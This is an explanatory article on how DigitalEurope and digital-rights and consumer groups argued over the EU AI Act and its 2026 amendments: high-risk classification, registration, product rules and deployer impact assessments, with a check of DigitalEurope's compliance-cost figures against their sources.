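# Civil society and consumer groups' opposition to DigitalEurope's positions on the EU AI Act

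## Who were the two sides, and how did each frame innovation and rights?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. DigitalEurope, a Brussels trade association for technology companies, lobbied on it from the drafting stage until the amending law of 2026, mostly for fewer and later obligations. A loose alliance of digital-rights, consumer and anti-lobbying groups wanted those obligations kept or widened. Both sides say they want innovation and protection. A Commission text published by the Council of the EU likewise describes the Act's purpose as encouraging innovation and the use of AI while strongly protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

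### What the Act regulates

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It allows high-risk systems if they meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, such as letting people know that they are talking to a chatbot, and most AI is subject to hardly any duties.

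Two lists in the Act determine which AI systems are high-risk. Annex III names sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws in two sections. The Act applies directly to AI in Section A products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, so their makers must follow both the Act and the product-safety laws. It affects Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, only through changes to the laws that already cover them. The law firm DLA Piper explains that the AI omnibus, the 2026 law amending the Act, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

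Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. A deployer, such as a bank or employer that uses the system, has fewer duties but can become a provider. *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), from the law firm CMS, gives the example of a recruiting team that builds its own AI agent to score and shortlist candidates, which may make the employer a provider of a high-risk system.

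General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, like those behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks and are built into many other companies' products. The AI Act sets separate duties for their providers. Texts from 2023 often call these models foundation models.

The Act sets broad requirements and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards written by European standards bodies. A company that follows these standards gets a "presumption of conformity", which leaves it to the authorities to disprove compliance, according to the European Commission's *Understanding standardisation AI Act*. The standards ran late, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists the delay among the reasons for the omnibus.

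### The organisations

DigitalEurope's *AI Act trilogues* (2023) lists about a hundred corporate members, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, but also Siemens, Philips, Bosch, Airbus, Bayer and ING. The other members it lists are 41 national trade associations, such as Bitkom in Germany and Numeum in France.

Its opponents are more varied. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of digital-rights organisations. BEUC is the federation of Europe's national consumer groups. Access Now is an international human-rights group that works on technology, and AlgorithmWatch investigates automated decision-making. LobbyControl in Germany and Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels monitor lobbying.

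EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch often sign the same open letters, together with dozens of smaller groups. BEUC signs some of these and also publishes on its own. In these letters, including the one of July 2025 against delaying the Act, the groups address the EU institutions and mostly argue against "industry" or "Big Tech" in general. Criticism of DigitalEurope by name tends to come from LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, which usually publish together and in January 2026 compared lobbying papers with the text of the omnibus.

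### DigitalEurope's frame

DigitalEurope wrote its October 2023 paper for the trilogues, the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. It said it strongly supported the Act's objectives but warned against "the pitfall of regulating out of fear". It asked for more consultation with industry and, above all, no additional rules where rules already exist. It argued that medical devices are already covered by their own regulation, recommender systems by the Digital Services Act, training data by copyright law, and impact assessments by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

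DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023), which 32 national associations signed a month later, argues more strongly for competitiveness. The signatories pointed out that only 8% of European companies used AI, against a Commission target of 75%, and asked legislators not to regulate foundation models "out of existence before they get a chance to scale". DigitalEurope's *Removing regulatory burden for a more competitive and resilient Europe* went further in 2025, calling for a 50% cut in reporting obligations. The Commission had promised cuts of 25% for large companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones (SMEs). When the Commission proposed the omnibus that November, DigitalEurope (2025) spoke of "trusted digital innovation" and wanted the package to focus on dealings between businesses "rather than on consumer aspects".

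Some of the supporting evidence is thin. DigitalEurope's *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023) draws on interviews with nine start-ups and SMEs, all of which the association had picked from nominees for its own award. A survey of 109 members, cited in the 2025 brief, found that compliance costs had risen by 13% in five years. EU consumer prices rose by more than a fifth over roughly the same period, so if members did not adjust their answers for inflation, their compliance costs fell in real terms.

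### Where the cost figures come from

The most important figure came from the joint statement of 2023, which cited "the Commission's own data" as showing that an SME with 50 employees could pay "well over €300,000" to place a single AI-enabled product on the market. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"* repeats the figure and attributes it to data compiled by the Commission.

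The footnote cites page 153 of the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote for the Commission. The page gives a range of €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in the first year, for a firm without a quality management system, meaning documented procedures that control how it designs, tests and corrects its products. The next page gives €159,000 to €202,000 for a firm that already has such a system.

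Both ranges are based on interviews with one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, which is a DigitalEurope member. He estimated the costs for a firm with 100 employees bringing one medical device to market. The study team then presented his numbers at a workshop, where six of 11 respondents judged them the most realistic.

| Cost for a firm of 100 employees (€) | No quality system yet | Quality system in place |
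|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the system | 80,100–160,100 | 5,380 |
| Staff training | 1,600 | 1,070 |
| Outside audit of the system | 32,550–65,100 | 32,550–65,100 |
| Information-security system and its audit | 62,550 | 62,550 |
| Documenting the system | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Documenting the product, with outside review | 13,000–37,500 | 13,000–37,500 |
| **Total, one-off** | **193,000–330,050** | **117,750–174,800** |
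| Upkeep per year | 71,400 | 71,400 |

To adjust the estimate from a company of 100 employees to one of 50, the team treated about half of the one-off costs as fixed and scaled the rest with headcount. The €319,000 is the top of a range. It includes the first year's upkeep in full and assumes a high-risk product, outside auditors and a company starting from nothing. The joint statement mentions none of these conditions.

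The Act as adopted lets providers of most Annex III systems check their own compliance, so a maker of hiring software would normally not have to pay an outside auditor. Medical-device makers often do need one, but device law already requires them to run a quality system, so they belong in the right-hand column. Probably few firms would face the whole €319,000 cost because of the AI Act.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) had made part of this point years earlier, in reply to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that had used figures from the CEPS study. It said that the full cost falls only on companies without a quality system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said the official impact assessment left this cost out because most AI makers already have such systems, and that counting it would be "misleading".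 That is hard to reconcile with DigitalEurope's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), a letter from nearly fifty associations, which credits the €319,000 to "the Commission's original impact assessment".

The supporting study also underestimates some costs. Most workshop participants thought its wage of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. It leaves out the cost of the months a product waits for its certificate. The table covers only the cost of proving compliance, and meeting the requirements would cost up to about €29,000 more per product. An advocate for industry could have used these gaps to make a reasonable case for a higher estimate.

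The 2026 letter gives a higher estimate, saying that initial costs "amount to €600,000 when including certification and staff costs", followed by up to €150,000 a year. The letter's footnote gives no source for the €150,000, which is twice the study's figure for upkeep. For the €600,000, it cites a different study, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel's *European AI Standards* (2025), from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which is based on interviews with 23 organisations.

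The day after the letter, DigitalEurope's director general gave the same range under her own name for a company of 50 workers. In the endnotes to *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) reaches it by adding €300,000 a year in operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. In Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, these figures come from different companies. One medical-technology firm estimated certification at over €200,000, some legal-technology firms reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000, and other AI providers gave the €100,000 for dedicated staff. Adding them up mixes yearly with one-off costs and probably counts some salaries twice, and the study's passage on costs gives no such total. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel accept that the individual amounts "might seem reasonable for high-risk AI system providers", but they worry about firms outside the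 high-risk category that feel pushed to comply anyway.

The letter also says that €600,000 means a loss of 30–40% of an SME's profits, but does not show the calculation. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, made a similar calculation in a paper that assumed a turnover of €10 million and a margin of 10%, which gives a profit of €1 million. On those assumptions, €600,000 would be 60% of profits. The letter's 30–40% instead fits its smaller figure, €319,000, which would be 32%.

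DigitalEurope's total for the whole economy is more clearly wrong. Its 2025 brief and Bonefeld-Dahl's article both list €3.3 billion a year in costs of complying with the Act among the burdens on Europe, but in the supporting study that figure is the upper estimate for the entire world in 2025. The study's range for the EU is €347 million to €726 million, or up to about €1.5 billion with conformity assessment added. An editor may have written the article's headline, which gives a figure of €31 billion that appears nowhere in the text. That figure matches the Center for Data Innovation's old estimate, which CEPS had called grossly exaggerated because it applied the cost of high-risk systems to all spending on AI.

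All these totals depend on what share of AI is high-risk. The supporting study assumed 10%. The *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) of 113 EU start-ups found 33–50%, but it predates the exemption legislators added in Article 6, and the respondents had an interest in the answer. For general-purpose models, a rival estimate comes from the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. It put the cost of the Parliament's draft duties at only 0.07–1.34% of the investment needed to build a model, even assuming San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation.

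The burden on small firms is real, but DigitalEurope's headline numbers overstate it. A defensible reading of its main source is roughly €160,000 to €200,000 for a first high-risk product at a 50-person firm that needs outside audits, which is still a lot of money.

### The critics' frame

The groups opposing DigitalEurope argue that lobbying created the idea that Europe must choose between innovation and regulation. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch centre that researches multinationals, traces through three EU digital laws the claim that regulation causes stagnation and makes Europe fall behind the United States and China. SOMO quotes DigitalEurope among those who made this claim about the AI Act. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory describes the effect after ChatGPT appeared: "The conversation moved from ethics to competitiveness". In this view, "simplification" is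 a euphemism for deregulation.

The consumer and rights groups also argue on economic grounds that people adopt technology they trust, so strong rights give European firms a selling point. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* carries a passage in which LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory argue that weak rules mainly help Google, Microsoft and Meta, and so make Europe more dependent on these companies.

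This last claim needs more support. Compliance has large fixed costs, which burden a firm of 50 people far more than a company like Microsoft. The Act is expected to weigh more heavily on SMEs, according to the supporting study, and Kilian, Jäck and Ebel found small companies largely absent from the committees that write the standards. Strict rules can entrench big companies too, and which effect is larger depends on the rule.

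The two sides disagree about whether it is worse to regulate AI too loosely or too strictly. If loose rules allow a hiring tool to wrongly screen out older applicants, those applicants are harmed, usually without learning of the error. If the tool is harmless but the rules are too strict, the developer pays for unnecessary audits or drops the product, and its customers lose something useful. DigitalEurope mostly discusses the second kind of error in its papers, while the rights groups discuss the first in their letters.

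The two sides disagree about the evidence of harm. "There's no evidence of harm to warrant tight oversight", Bonefeld-Dahl writes of AI in machinery, medical devices and radio equipment. The argument has some force in those sectors, since accidents with machines tend to be visible and safety law already covers them. It applies poorly to hiring or credit, where a rejected applicant rarely has anything to report unless someone had to keep records and check for bias.

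DigitalEurope offers company estimates and stories of abandoned projects as evidence of regulatory burden. According to Bonefeld-Dahl, one manufacturer went through the AI Act's requirements and then gave up on an AI camera that would have stopped animals from triggering night-time shutdowns. Her list of those requirements includes data protection impact assessments, which are a duty under the GDPR. The article does not name the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot check whether its camera was high-risk. The critics distrust such evidence because its suppliers stand to gain from the conclusion, and SOMO documents how often technology companies paid for studies that favoured them. This conflict of interest is a good reason to check a figure, but it does not show whether the figure is wrong.

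### Lobbying money and DigitalEurope's reply

The digital industry's yearly lobbying budget in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to a study by the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, summarised in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025) reports that Meta spent the most, at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* adds that the two groups counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023.

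The totals come from the EU transparency register, in which organisations declare their own spending, so they are only as accurate as those declarations. They also cover a whole industry and every digital law, so they do not show how much DigitalEurope spent on the AI Act or what any of the spending achieved.

The lower figure in the same groups' June 2026 report, covered in *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026), does not show a fall in spending. The report counted only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million a year (The Brussels Times, *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025*, 2026), and the watchdogs call its overall total an underestimate.

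In early 2026 the Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit that asks companies to answer allegations against them, asked the organisations named in two of the watchdogs' publications to respond. One publication was the January comparison, and the other concerned the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law. The Centre records that Google and Meta did not respond. DigitalEurope (2026) replied on 23 February.

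In its reply, DigitalEurope rejects Corporate Europe Observatory's "recurring characterisation" of it as representing "only or primarily 'Big Tech'". It says large technology companies are a small part of its membership of 120 corporations and 43 national associations, which together represent more than 56,000 businesses. It adds that each member has one vote and all corporate members pay the same fee, and that its work on the omnibus centres on machinery, health technology, energy and cybersecurity firms. On the Digital Fairness Act, it accuses Corporate Europe Observatory of misreading a call for "regulatory restraint and coherence" as an attack on human rights.

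DigitalEurope is right by headcount. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft make up about 5% of the corporations on the October 2023 list, and would hold around 3% of the votes once national associations are included. The list is older than the reply, but the five would still be a small minority after the net gain of 15 corporations since then. DigitalEurope's president in 2025 came from Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment maker. The description of the corporate members as coming "from across the European industrial spectrum" is less accurate. Only about thirty of those on the list have their headquarters in Europe, even counting Britain and Switzerland, and most of the rest are American or Asian groups that do business there.

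Equal votes and fees also do not determine who drafts a position paper. A company with a large Brussels office can send someone to every working group, which a mid-sized manufacturer cannot do. The reply contains no information about who drafts the papers or attends the groups, and it does not identify any position on the AI Act that the watchdogs wrongly attributed to DigitalEurope.

"Primarily Big Tech" is wrong as a description of DigitalEurope's members, but whether Big Tech stood to gain most from its demands has to be argued separately for each demand. Moving machinery to Section B serves Siemens and Bosch, and it is hard to see what Meta would gain from it. The light regime for general-purpose models that DigitalEurope sought in 2023 mattered most to the few companies able to build such models, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, though every member that builds on those models also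 had some stake in it.

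## Which AI systems should count as high-risk?

### Who decides: the list or the provider?

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act defined high-risk systems by the uses listed in Annex III, so a provider could check the list to see whether its system counted. Because hiring was listed, hiring software was high-risk even if it played only a small part in the decision.

The Council and the Parliament each added a condition for listed systems to count as high-risk. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to leave out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament wanted a listed system to count only if it posed a "significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would notify a national authority, which would have three months to respond.

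On 7 September 2023, 118 organisations, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, BEUC and EDRi, asked legislators to drop both filters and restore the Commission's wording. In *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, they blamed "Big Tech and other industry players" but did not name DigitalEurope, which published its own proposal more than five weeks later.

They saw a loophole in letting a company subject to the law decide whether the law applied to it. Three of the signatories wrote in EDRi's article introducing the statement, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023), that companies "have profit incentives to understate the risks". High-risk status costs money, so even an honest provider has a reason to judge a borderline product not high-risk. The 118 signatories also expected countries to interpret "high-risk" differently, authorities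 to lack the staff to check self-assessments, and careful developers to lose business to careless ones.

The German consumer federation vzbv (2023), one of the signatories, had argued in July that the entries in Annex III were already specific uses, so a second layer of assessment was unnecessary. Some entries are more specific than others. "Recruitment" covers both software that rejects applicants and software that tidies up their CVs, and the groups did not explain why the full set of duties should apply to the second kind. BEUC's *AI Act* (2023), a letter to negotiators on 2 October, repeated the demand that everything in Annex III automatically count as high-risk.

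The negotiating round that began that day ended without agreement on classification, according to a note of 17 October in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). So the question was still open when DigitalEurope published its trilogue paper on 16 October. It proposed to merge the two filters. A listed system would be high-risk only if it met both of these conditions:

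- it poses a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights; and
- it makes decisions autonomously, or informs them so directly that it materially influences them and reduces a person's autonomy in deciding.

A system would have had to meet both conditions to count as high-risk, so the test was narrower than the Parliament's, which required only significant risk.

DigitalEurope also wanted to drop the notification. Providers would instead write down why their system posed no significant risk and show the document to authorities on request, as companies already do with certain assessments when they transfer personal data abroad. Otherwise, it argued, authorities might have to handle "hundreds of notifications per month", and the procedure would become an unintended approval process with delays of up to 12 months.

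DigitalEurope gave no calculation for either number. It did not specify whether it meant hundreds of notifications a month for each authority or for the whole EU, where 300 a month would average about 11 per member state. To reach 12 months, it assumed that authorities would object to notifications just to gain time, and it did not show how the Parliament's three months would grow to twelve. Its concern about staffing was still reasonable, and the 118 organisations shared it. But they concluded that providers should not assess themselves at all, while DigitalEurope concluded that authorities should review only the cases they choose.

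### The exemption in the final Act

The basis of the compromise was written down before DigitalEurope's proposal. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 25 September, describes a "rule-exception approach" in which a listed system is high-risk by default and the provider can conclude otherwise only under set criteria. According to the note, the Parliament wanted to loosen those criteria to give providers more freedom.

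Article 6(3) of the final Act follows this approach. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The provider cannot rely on a general feeling that the risk is low, however. The European Commission's *Article 6* lists four conditions, of which the system must meet at least one:

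- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their performance at work. Another technology trade body, DOT Europe (2023), had asked negotiators to count profiling only when it has significant legal effects on individuals, but the final article has no such limit.

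DigitalEurope got much of what it wanted on procedure, since providers document their own assessments and can sell a system without waiting for an authority's answer. The 118 organisations did not get their main demand, but the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which include many of those the organisations were most worried about. The Act also requires providers to enter exempted systems in a public EU database.

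### Two recruitment tools

Suppose an employer receives 200 applications for one job. It could use a tool that copies each application into a standard form, with separate boxes for education and work history. It could also use a tool that scores and ranks the candidates.

| Rule | Tool that reformats applications | Tool that ranks candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft | High-risk, if its purpose counts as recruitment | High-risk |
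| DigitalEurope's test | Not high-risk | Probably high-risk, but the provider could argue otherwise |
| Act as adopted | Exempt as a narrow procedural task | High-risk, because it profiles people |

The reformatting tool is the best example to use against the 2021 draft, because it makes no judgement about anyone, yet its provider could have faced the same duties as the maker of the ranking tool. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines list converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, which fits this tool well. The tool can still do harm, though. If it fails to read a foreign diploma and leaves the education box empty, the applicant may miss out on the job without knowing why.

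DigitalEurope's test was flawed because it could leave the ranking tool out of the high-risk category. A fair reading would include the tool, since a wrong score can keep someone from getting a job and the order of the list influences whom the recruiter calls. But if the recruiter can open all 200 applications and ignore the order, the provider could argue that the recruiter's autonomy is intact and that the tool therefore fails the test's second condition, even though the recruiter will probably never get as far as number 180.

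This argument does not help the provider under the final Act, because scoring candidates on their personal data is profiling. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are also strict about human involvement. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the draft, human intervention does not by itself take a listed use out of Annex III.

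The Act handles both of these tools sensibly. Self-assessment matters more for products in between, such as one that condenses each job application into three lines for the recruiter. Its provider could call that a preparatory task, and makes the first judgement on whether it is one, but the answer depends on what the summary leaves out.

### The register of exempted systems

The Council note of September 2023 gives "traceability and oversight" as the reason for requiring documentation, registration and random checks. Registration matters because an authority can ask for a provider's assessment only if it knows the system exists.

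In its *Digital simplification package* (June 2025), DigitalEurope asked legislators to abolish the duty to register both high-risk and exempted systems, along with the EU and national databases. It argued that listing an exempted system in a database built for high-risk AI gives the false impression that the system carries all the high-risk duties. It also warned that a collection of sensitive uses, some of them public, would be "an intelligence source for malicious actors".

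The security argument is somewhat persuasive for systems that help run power grids or water supplies, although the Act already requires high-risk systems of that kind to be listed in national registers. It is weak for a tool that reformats CVs, because the tool's name and purpose are probably on the provider's website. A clear label would correct the false impression.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to end registration only for exempted systems. DigitalEurope welcomed this in *AI omnibus* (2026) and again asked for the remaining registration requirements to be removed. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which responds to the Commission's proposal and not to DigitalEurope, defended registering exempted systems as the only transparency and accountability mechanism attached to self-exemption. This was slightly exaggerated, since providers would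 still have had to document their assessments and show them on request. BEUC argued more convincingly that without a register, neither authorities nor consumer groups could see how often companies use the exemption, in which sectors, or whether a pattern of misuse is emerging.

Access Now, EDRi, BEUC, AlgorithmWatch and others made a similar case in *A call to EU legislators*, a joint letter to the EU institutions. They imagined one country with 3,000 exemptions and another with six, a difference nobody would notice without a register. They also quoted the Commission's estimate that a company would save two and a half hours of work, or €100. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be hard to present as a threat to European competitiveness.

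The Parliament sided with the groups on this point in March 2026. The adopted omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2026), keeps the duty to register exempted systems and calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But it deletes from the form that providers fill in both the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk and the list of member states where the system is available.

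The public, including rejected applicants and consumer groups, will therefore see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not the provider's reasoning. Authorities can still request the full assessment. The second deletion removes the information needed for the joint letter's comparison between countries. The Annex III rules do not apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how many providers will rely on these conditions.

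### Toys, smartwatches and medical devices

The two sides argued about whether the rules for AI in regulated products should be in the AI Act itself, as for Section A products, or in each sector's own law, as for Section B. An AI system is high-risk under Section A if it is a Section A product or a safety component of one, and that product must undergo an outside conformity assessment. Notified bodies, the testing organisations that governments authorise to certify products, carry out these assessments.

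In a June 2025 paper, DigitalEurope asked for all Annex I products to come under the Section B approach. It feared that manufacturers would face two sets of standards and that there would be too few notified bodies to certify their products. For medical devices, it cited a figure from TEAM-NB, an association of notified bodies, that only about 20 of 44 bodies planned to seek authorisation under the AI Act. DigitalEurope also wanted a guarantee that sector rules would never go beyond the AI Act's requirements. In December 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate health package, to move medical devices to Section B. DigitalEurope took this as a precedent and asked for the same treatment for machinery, radio equipment and the other products on the list.

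The Parliament went a long way towards this in its position of 26 March 2026, which would have removed Section A. BEUC warned the same day, in *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026), that toys, smartwatches and medical devices could lose the Act's direct protection. On 8 April, 32 organisations followed with the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), posted by the European hospital federation HOPE. The signatories included BEUC, EDRi, Access Now, European doctors' and hospital associations, and testing bodies such as TÜV-Verband, whose members earn money from certification and so had a commercial interest in the outcome.

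The 32 organisations pointed out that the EU's newly adopted toy safety law relies on the AI Act to deal with AI in toys, so removing toys from Section A would leave a gap in that law. They added that legislators would have to amend about twelve laws to restore AI rules. In a further letter of 5 May, BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), four organisations argued that there was no duplication to remove, because the sector laws hardly address AI-specific risks. All these texts are addressed to the EU institutions, and none names DigitalEurope.

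DigitalEurope complained mainly about procedure, because the same notified body would need two authorisations and the same device would face two sets of standards. BEUC and its allies replied on substance, where they had the better case. A law that requires a scanner to be electrically safe does not necessarily require anyone to check whether its software was trained on too few women. Manufacturers can face duplicate paperwork even when the two laws cover different risks, but legislators can fix that with a joint procedure, without taking the product out of the Act.

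Two of BEUC's examples, toys and smartwatches, were never high-risk simply because they contained AI. A doll that uses AI only to tell stories would probably have fallen outside the category anyway, because the storytelling is not a safety component. Medical devices are a stronger example, since software that helps diagnose patients often needs outside certification.

### What legislators did with the product rules

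Only machinery moved to Section B. Toys, radio equipment and medical devices stayed in Section A, although the Commission's health package would still move medical devices to Section B through a separate law.

DigitalEurope did get some relief for products that stayed. Notified bodies can use a single application and a unified assessment where their sector's law provides for one. AI used only for convenience, performance or quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs outside assessment solely because of risks such as radio interference no longer meets the test for high-risk status. This change could take some smartwatches out of the category, so BEUC's concern about them had some basis.

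The omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection, so that makers of those products can skip the matching AI Act duty. The overall level of protection must not fall. If BEUC and its allies are right that the sector laws contain almost nothing equivalent, the Commission will be able to waive few duties.

The Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and incident reporting. Until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

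The European Trade Union Confederation objects to this arrangement. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and never triggers the emergency brake, with no record to show what went wrong. They blame lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, but do not name DigitalEurope. They also complain that the safeguards will remain unsettled until August 2028.

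The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for all Annex I products to that same date, so a forklift maker would have had no such duties before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. Ståhl and Romani's stronger argument is that nobody knows how completely the Commission will carry the safeguards over. If the Commission is late, the safeguards will apply to medical devices before they apply to machinery.

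The omission of Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers, from the articles that the Commission must carry over should worry the unions more than the date. The articles carried over bind manufacturers, whereas Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The AI Act no longer imposes this duty for AI safety components in machinery, so workers will have to rely on other labour and safety law to be told.

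## Which duties should fall on deployers, and which on makers of general-purpose AI?

The Commission's 2021 draft put nearly all the duties for high-risk AI on providers. Deployers, which it called "users", had to do little more than follow a system's instructions, monitor it and keep its logs.

### What civil society asked for in 2021

In November 2021 more than 110 organisations asked for much more in *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and seven other groups drafted this declaration, which BEUC and LobbyControl did not sign. It responds to the Commission's draft and does not mention DigitalEurope. The signatories argued that a provider cannot foresee all of a system's effects before selling it, because many of them depend on how the buyer uses it. They wanted deployers to do three things before using any high-risk system:

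- carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which would name the groups likely to be affected and also cover accessibility, the environment and the wider public interest;
- check that the system complies with the Act; and
- register the use in the EU database, along with the results of the assessment.

The signatories also wanted people to know when a high-risk system was involved in a decision about them, and to have a right to an explanation. Their registration demand went furthest, as they wanted the public to see who used each product and for what, whereas the Commission's database would have listed just the products.

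The final Act includes part of this. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that ranks job applicants with high-risk software does not need one. People get a right to an explanation, and deployers must tell them when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them. But only public authorities have to register their use of a system.

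### DigitalEurope's objections

In October 2023 DigitalEurope called the Parliament's version of the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) "merely duplicative". It argued that providers' risk assessments already protect fundamental rights, that the GDPR's data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) cover the same ground, and that many industrial systems raise no fundamental rights issues. If legislators insisted on several assessments, DigitalEurope wanted companies to be able to combine them. In June 2025 it asked legislators to replace FRIAs with DPIAs. It also wanted to delete the standard questionnaire that the Commission's AI Office is to write and the duty to notify an authority of the results.

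The 2025 paper wrongly describes Article 27 as a duty on "providers of high-risk AI systems". This was probably a slip, since a footnote in the same paper gives a roughly correct account of who has to comply. But it makes the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) look like one more task for companies that already have to assess their own products.

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a network of human-rights groups, made the opposite mistake. Its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) presents the FRIA as a requirement for high-risk systems in general. The paper responds to BusinessEurope and Bitkom, a DigitalEurope member, rather than to DigitalEurope itself. It argues that the two assessments differ "in both form and scope" but gives no example.

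DigitalEurope also argued in 2023 that risk management should focus on health and safety, which companies can define and measure, "whilst fundamental rights are more subjective and case-specific". The distinction has some merit. A laboratory can measure how far a robot arm travels after someone presses the stop button, but if a bank approves 70% of applicants from one group and 60% from another, no one can tell from those figures alone whether it is discriminating.

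The 2021 declaration partly agreed. It called for technical standards to cover only genuinely technical matters and for legislators to keep control of questions such as how to reduce bias. But it said that if the harm depends on the case, the organisation handling the case should examine it. That seems right, since a provider's general assessment could hardly be enough if rights are as case-specific as DigitalEurope says.

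### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 using income, payment history and postcode. Staff reject nearly everyone who scores below 40. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a study for Corporate Europe Observatory, describes how such a system can become biased. If people with a certain skin colour have lower credit scores in the training data, the system learns to give similar applicants low scores. This can happen even if the bank never records skin colour, because a postcode may partly reveal it.

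The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment here, because the bank evaluates people automatically and bases important decisions on the result. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment overlaps with it but includes some further questions.

| Question for the bank | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Which personal data do we use, and do we need them? | Yes | Not separately |
| Could the score lead to discrimination? | Yes, as a risk of processing applicants' data | Yes, for each group likely to be affected |
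| How does the score enter the loan decision, and how often will we use it? | In part | Yes |
| Who oversees the system and can overrule it? | Only as a possible safeguard | Yes |
| What happens if the system causes harm, and where can people complain? | Only as a possible safeguard | Yes |
| Do we have to inform an authority? | Only if a high risk remains despite safeguards | Yes |

DigitalEurope is right that the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) overlaps heavily with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A DPIA has to consider risks to people's rights and freedoms in general, not just their privacy, so a careful bank would already examine its use of postcodes. The FRIA makes this harder to skip because the bank has to name the groups at risk, such as recent immigrants with a short credit history, and decide in advance what to do when the system fails them. It also has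 to consider people whose data it does not process, such as a rejected applicant's family.

The Act lets the bank combine the DPIA and the FRIA. Where the DPIA already answers one of the FRIA's questions, the FRIA only has to add what is missing, so the bank can keep a single document with a few extra pages. This gave DigitalEurope its fallback demand of 2023. DigitalEurope acknowledges this in its 2025 paper and concedes that the two assessments "differ in focus". The remaining dispute is over the extra questions, the questionnaire and the notification. The questionnaire could save a small bank some work if it can paste in answers from its DPIA. The Commission did not include DigitalEurope's request in its omnibus proposal of November 2025.

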